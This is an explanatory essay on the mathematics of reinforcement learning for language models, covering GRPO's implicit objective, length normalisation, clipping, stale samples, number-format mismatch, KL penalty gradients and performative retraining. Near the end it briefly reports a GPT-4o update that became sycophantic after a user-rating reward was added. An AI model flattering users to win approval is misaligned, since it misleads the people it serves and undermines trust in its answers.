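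A step that raises GRPO's objective can lower the average reward. Suppose a step lowers p from 0.50 to 0.47 on one prompt and raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 on another. The average reward drops from 0.255 to 0.245. But 2 arcsin √p falls by 0.060 on the first prompt and rises by 0.083 on the second, so GRPO's objective, summed over the two prompts, rises by 0.023. This trade-off arises only when the prompts share weights, as did the conflict between states in the previous section.

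This result depends heavily on group size. Davis and Recht also give the exact function for a finite group. For groups of 8, the multiplier at p = 0.01 is only 2.6, because 92 per cent of such groups contain no right answer and contribute nothing. With the function for groups of 8, the step above lowers the objective by 0.030 instead of raising it. Even with groups of 64, the objective rises by only about 0.003. On very hard prompts, GRPO with small groups is therefore much closer to following the average reward than the arcsine formula implies.

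All three functions in the table are largest when the model answers every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht conclude that, for a model flexible enough to do that, the choice between them matters little except for its effect on the path of training. They see no reason to prefer any of them to p itself. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) illustrates this effect with 6,000 simulated prompts, each with a single weight of its own, and groups of 8. In the simulation, 17 per cent of GRPO's gradient came from prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. Within 150 steps, GRPO raised the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest to 0.99. Because the prompts shared no weights, the simulation does not test whether GRPO sacrifices average reward in a real model.

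### Dividing by response length

The original form of GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones, because a long incorrect response spreads its penalty over more tokens.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, each with its own score. The correct response has 100 tokens and probability 0.5. The two wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and probability 0.25 each. The update lowers the score of the short wrong response 3.8 times as fast as that of the long one. Without the division by length, both scores would fall at the same rate.

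The division also destroys the potential function, even for a single prompt. Write |y| for the length of a response, u for the average of R/|y|, and v for the average of 1/|y|. For a large group, and before dividing by the standard deviation, the average update is

F = ∇u − p∇v

Subtracting the mean reward normally has no effect on the average update, but here it leaves the term p∇v. For any two weights, the cross-derivatives of F differ by

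(∂p/∂w₁)(∂v/∂w₂) − (∂p/∂w₂)(∂v/∂w₁)

up to sign. This is zero only if accuracy and length respond to the two weights in the same proportions. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Dividing by the standard deviation as well does not restore the symmetry in general. So with length normalisation, GRPO need not climb any fixed function.

Liu and colleagues tested the practical effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition maths questions. They compared GRPO with a version they call Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Responses got longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept getting longer once the reward was rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test questions were also substantially shorter. This is good evidence that GRPO's normalisation makes responses longer than the task requires, though the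 comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. People have often taken longer responses as a sign that a model is learning to reason, which was only partly true in these runs.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on the right ones alone. This fits the explanation that the push towards length comes from the wrong responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is not very significant within a single GRPO step, because the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance. That is compatible with the curves of Liu and colleagues, because a small push can add up over a run if it keeps the same direction.

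The bias also appears in PPO code. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code in five open-source libraries for training language models, and all five divided by response length. The PPO formula does not include this division, so these libraries optimise a different objective from the one in the formula.

### Clipping

Like PPO, GRPO usually takes several clipped steps on each batch of responses, so the surrogate it follows changes with every batch. Clipping also pushes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose a coin flip decides each response's reward, and updates on other responses in the batch have already raised a token's probability by more than the limit ε. Clipping removes the upward push if the response gets the high reward, but the downward push remains if it gets the low one, so on average the update lowers the token's probability. By the same argument, the update on average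 raises a token's probability if it has fallen by more than ε.

These two effects change the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because that would take its probability above 1. The upper limit therefore restricts increases only for less likely tokens, which makes the policy less varied. The lower limit restricts decreases in a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies both biases, and notes that plain stochastic gradients would avoid them but are typically less stable and need more samples. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets the upper limit further out than the lower one.

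Entropy can change under uninformative rewards even without clipping. In a simulated choice between two actions, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that unclipped GRPO raised entropy under such rewards, but only when the policy started out strongly skewed towards one action.

### Stale samples

Large training systems often generate responses while updating the weights, so the weights may have changed several times before a response reaches the trainer. One can correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by an importance weight, which is the same ratio of new to old probability that PPO clips.

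Weighting each token separately corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which still comes from the old model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result of such corrections as an "unbiased estimator for a modified objective". A full correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in a response, and this product is very noisy for long responses. If each token's log-weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the log-weight of a 10,000-token response has a standard deviation of 1, and two equally informative responses can easily differ in weight by a factor of ten.

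The harm from stale samples depends on their age. *GAC* (2026) compares methods on seven reasoning benchmarks at a staleness of 16. Training on fresh samples gave Qwen3-8B an average accuracy of 53.8 per cent. Existing methods for stale data ended 4 to 5 points lower, while the paper's method, which controls how gradients align, reached 53.7 per cent. At a staleness of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed completely.

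*DORA* (2026) found that a lag of one update made almost no difference to the accuracy of responses. Fresh responses were right 58.9 per cent of the time and stale ones 55.6 per cent, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so the weights are more likely to change before the response is finished, and the median stale response was 47 per cent longer. This finding does not directly show that slightly stale responses are as good to train on, because a response can be right and still give a misleading gradient for the current weights.

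The two results are consistent if the harm grows with the lag. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that training with a fixed clipping limit becomes more brittle as the lag grows. It also points out that the importance weight mixes real changes in the policy with differences between the programs that compute the probabilities.

### Two programs, two policies

Those differences exist even when no update has taken place. Most systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round and order their calculations differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The samples then come from a policy μ while the gradient is for a policy π, and the average update for a reward R is

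E_μ[R∇ln π]

This is the gradient of the expected reward only if μ and π are equal. If they differ in a way that depends on the weights, it need not be the gradient of any function. It is also unclear which policy's reward should count as the objective, since training adjusts π but users get μ.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the mismatch to the number format. BF16, the usual choice, covers a very wide range of sizes, but coarsely, so the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, which also uses 16 bits, it is about 1.001. On long maths responses, FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

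They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100 per cent on these. They used GRPO without its length and standard-deviation terms, and some runs added importance weights to correct for the mismatch. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries.

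| Method | Peak training accuracy | Later collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% | Yes |
| BF16, capped weight for each token | 82% and 88% | Yes |
| BF16, one weight for the whole response | 95% | No |
| FP16 in both programs | About 99% | No |

In another run, training stayed in BF16 but sampling used a 32-bit format. This run was also stable, though sampling took nearly three times as long. Since the training program had not changed, this suggests that the mismatch caused the collapse, rather than some other weakness of BF16 training.

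For mixture-of-experts models, the evidence for FP16 is mixed. These models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 made training more stable in one such model. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit in Qwen1.5-MoE. After training on school maths problems, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 30.99 per cent without any correction and 31.02 per cent with FP16. The results may differ partly because Qi and colleagues combined FP16 with importance weights in their mixture-of-experts runs.

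Exact importance weights raised the average to 32.48 in the same experiment, but they give enormous weights to a few tokens on which the two programs disagree sharply. Yu and colleagues calculate that, in a trained model, exact weighting makes their bound on the gradient error more than 20 times as large as it would be with no weighting. Their own method caps each weight at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is here the token's probability in the training program. A token with p = 0.5 can have a weight of up to 2.15, but one with p = 0.99 only up to about 1.02. The cap adds a small bias but reduces noise, and the method reached 34.78. The best existing method reached 34.18, which is close given that each figure is an average over three runs.

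### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

Many runs subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy π close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence,

KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[ln(π/π_ref)]

which is zero when the policies are the same. Programmers often estimate it from sampled responses and let the software differentiate the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this usually gives the wrong gradient. The weights affect the divergence partly by changing which responses the model samples, and differentiating the estimate misses that part. The table shows what happens to three common estimates.

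| Estimate from one response | Is its average the KL divergence? | Average gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ln(π/π_ref) | Yes | Zero |
| ln(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | Yes | That of KL(π_ref, π) |
| ½(ln(π/π_ref))² | No | That of KL(π, π_ref), as intended |

The first estimate is accurate, but it only adds noise to the gradient. The second, which GRPO's original version uses, penalises the divergence with the two policies swapped. Only the third has the intended gradient, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

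The swap changes where training ends up. Suppose that two possible responses have rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy chooses the better one 1 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the intended objective is highest when the policy chooses the better response 2.7 per cent of the time, and the swapped objective is highest at 10 per cent. With β = 0.1, the figures are 99.6 and 90 per cent. The swapped penalty is therefore weaker than the intended one when β = 1 and stronger when β = 0.1.

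For a single decision like this, the swapped penalty is still a fixed function. But a language model makes one decision per token, and most code adds up a separate penalty for each, ignoring how each token affects the text that follows and therefore the later penalties. Tang and Munos conclude that the second estimate, applied token by token, does not give even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

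In their experiments, the mistake mattered little while the policy stayed close to the reference. When they trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on maths problems, the second estimate and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same divergence, while the first estimate let the policy drift further for the same reward. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion, the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, but the second estimate made little progress. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence even faster.

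*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found a difference even in ordinary reward training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the second estimate trained stably, but subtracting the first estimate from the reward worked better, on problems like those in the training data and on other kinds. Moving the log-ratio into the reward corrects the gradient, because the policy gradient then accounts for its effect on which responses the model samples. Both methods also remained stable with stale samples, while training without a KL penalty did not.

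### Objectives that depend on the model

In the cases so far, a given response to a given prompt always earns the same reward. That may not hold for the many language models that learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If the reward model stays fixed, so does the objective. But as the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the predictions become less reliable. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but the objective then changes from round to round, much as a deep Q-network's loss changes when its target network does.

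Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of models that influence their own data. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on an example z. One can then ask for two different things:

- An optimal model minimises the performative risk, E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ). This takes into account that changing θ changes the data.
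- A stable model minimises the loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the definitions so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of directly on its weights.

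However, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, emphasise. Take a single weight θ with loss θ²/2 − zθ, and suppose that deploying θ makes the average of z equal to 1 + 0.25θ. For fixed data, the best θ is the average of z. Starting from zero, retraining therefore gives 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, and settles at 4/3, or about 1.33. The performative risk is

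θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ

which is lowest at θ = 2.

Retraining from the best point, θ = 2, makes the loss worse. At that point the average of z is 1.5 and the loss is −1. Retraining on these data gives θ = 1.5 and lowers the loss on them to −1.125. But deploying the new model lowers the average of z to 1.375, and the loss on the new data is −0.94. Anyone who measured each model only on its training data would record an improvement.

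With one weight, small gradient steps at least follow some fixed function, here 0.375θ² − θ. With two weights, they need not. Let the loss be ‖θ‖²/2 − z · θ, and let the average of z be (1, 0) plus r times θ rotated by a quarter turn, so that the data respond at right angles to any change in the model. If people deploy the model after every step and collect fresh data, the average update is

η(1 − θ₁ − rθ₂, rθ₁ − θ₂)

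Its cross-derivatives are −ηr and ηr, so it has no potential. Very small steps spiral into the stable point, and the squared distance from that point is a Lyapunov function. Each step multiplies the distance by

√((1 − η)² + η²r²)

which is less than 1 only if η < 2/(1 + r²). For r = 2, the limit is 0.4. At η = 0.1 the distance shrinks by about 8 per cent a step, and at η = 0.5 it grows by about 12 per cent. Full retraining on each new set of data corresponds to η = 1, and doubles the distance every round. Even if the steps are small enough to converge, the stable point for r = 2 is (0.2, 0.4), with a performative risk of −0.1, while the best point is (1, 0), with a risk of −0.5.

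### Preference training in practice

Letting a model influence its own training data can also help. Preference training often works better when the comparisons come from the current model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) tested this using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, so its loss function is fixed too. Online training generates new pairs as the model changes, and a semi-online version updates the generating model only periodically. On maths problems and instruction following, the online and semi-online versions performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline training.

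So training on a fixed loss does not guarantee a better model. Offline pairs can stop reflecting the current model's mistakes well. The similar results for online and semi-online training suggest that the data need not be completely up to date. But the experiment did not retrain the reward model on new human judgements, so it doesn't show whether repeated retraining leads to drift or cycling.

Some developers have documented that kind of retraining. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it updated its preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes weekly batches of human comparisons. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's responses, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of responses. In both cases, most of the feedback came from people hired to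 give it.

Other systems have learned from ordinary use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it trains its autocomplete model with policy gradients on whether users accept its suggestions. It releases new versions frequently because the method needs data from the current model. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changed objective clearly produced a worse model, but this was a single update rather than a cycle.

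The rotating example proves that repeated retraining can cycle, but not that it does so in language models. Such a cycle could be hard to notice. With r = 1 and full retraining, the model fits each round's data as well as possible, yet after four rounds it is back where it started. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one, on the latest data, would see an improvement every time. A developer who compared new versions with much older ones, using a fixed set of prompts and the same judges throughout, would detect the cycle.
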